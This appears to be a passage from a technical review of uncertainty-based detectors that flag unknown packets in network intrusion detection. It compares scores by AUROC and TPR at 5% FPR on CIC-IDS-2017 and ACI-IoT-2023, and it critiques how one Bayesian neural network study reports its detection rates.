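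They compared two simple scores with three versions of a second model that predicts whether the classifier is wrong. The confidence score is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. SHAP values estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and information gain measures how useful each feature is to the trees.

| Score | CIC-IDS-2017: AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | ACI-IoT-2023: AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
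|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.710 | 21.2% | 0.916 | 43.5% |
| Entropy | 0.723 | 21.2% | 0.919 | 46.2% |
| Second model, class probabilities | 0.728 | 14.5% | 0.921 | 48.9% |
| Second model, SHAP values | 0.745 | 14.5% | 0.938 | 59.0% |
| Second model, information gain | 0.725 | 14.2% | 0.921 | 46.9% |

On CIC-IDS-2017, the version with SHAP values has the best AUROC but catches about a third fewer unknown packets at 5% FPR than the simple scores. An operator who chose by AUROC would therefore pick the wrong method for use at 5% FPR. On ACI-IoT-2023, the detector misses 41% of the unknown packets despite its high AUROC of 0.938.

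Half of the packets in these tests were unknown, so a TPR of 59% and an FPR of 5% mean that 92% of alarms are true. If 100 packets in a million were unknown, only 0.12% of alarms would be true at the same TPR and FPR.

The test may also make the detectors look worse than they are. Tran and colleagues built the known half of the test set so that the classifier had mislabelled one in six packets, far more than usual. Mislabelled packets tend to have high uncertainty, so they raise the threshold needed for a 5% FPR. With a natural mix of known packets, the threshold would probably be lower and the TPR higher.

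Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues (2023) report much higher detection rates in *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*. They removed all denial-of-service packets from the training data, then trained BNNs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow but more accurate sampling method described earlier. Their best BNN flagged 89.1% of the omitted CIC-IDS-2017 packets at a 5% significance level and 86.9% at 0.1%.

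These levels are settings of a statistical test, not FPRs. Each sampled network gives a packet a certainty, the gap between its two highest class probabilities, so each packet has a distribution of certainties. The system uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare this distribution with that of correctly classified packets in general, and flags the packet if the two differ significantly. It also flags a packet if its distribution does *not* differ significantly from those of several predicted classes, because a familiar packet should match only one.

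Under that second rule, a lower significance level makes the system more likely to flag a packet. Wong and colleagues report p-values of 0.891, 0.047, 0.035 and 0.024 for one omitted attack packet's four predicted classes. At the 5% level, the packet matches only the first class and looks familiar. At 0.1%, it matches all four and the system flags it. The significance level therefore sets no upper limit on false alarms.

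Wong and colleagues do not report how many familiar packets their rules flag. Without that number, their detection rate of 89.1% can't be compared with Tran and colleagues' 14% to 21% on the same dataset, or with UC-BNN's average of 39% below 20% FPR. A detector that flagged 89.1% of all packets at random would have the same detection rate. Applying both rules to the familiar test packets would give the false alarm rate.
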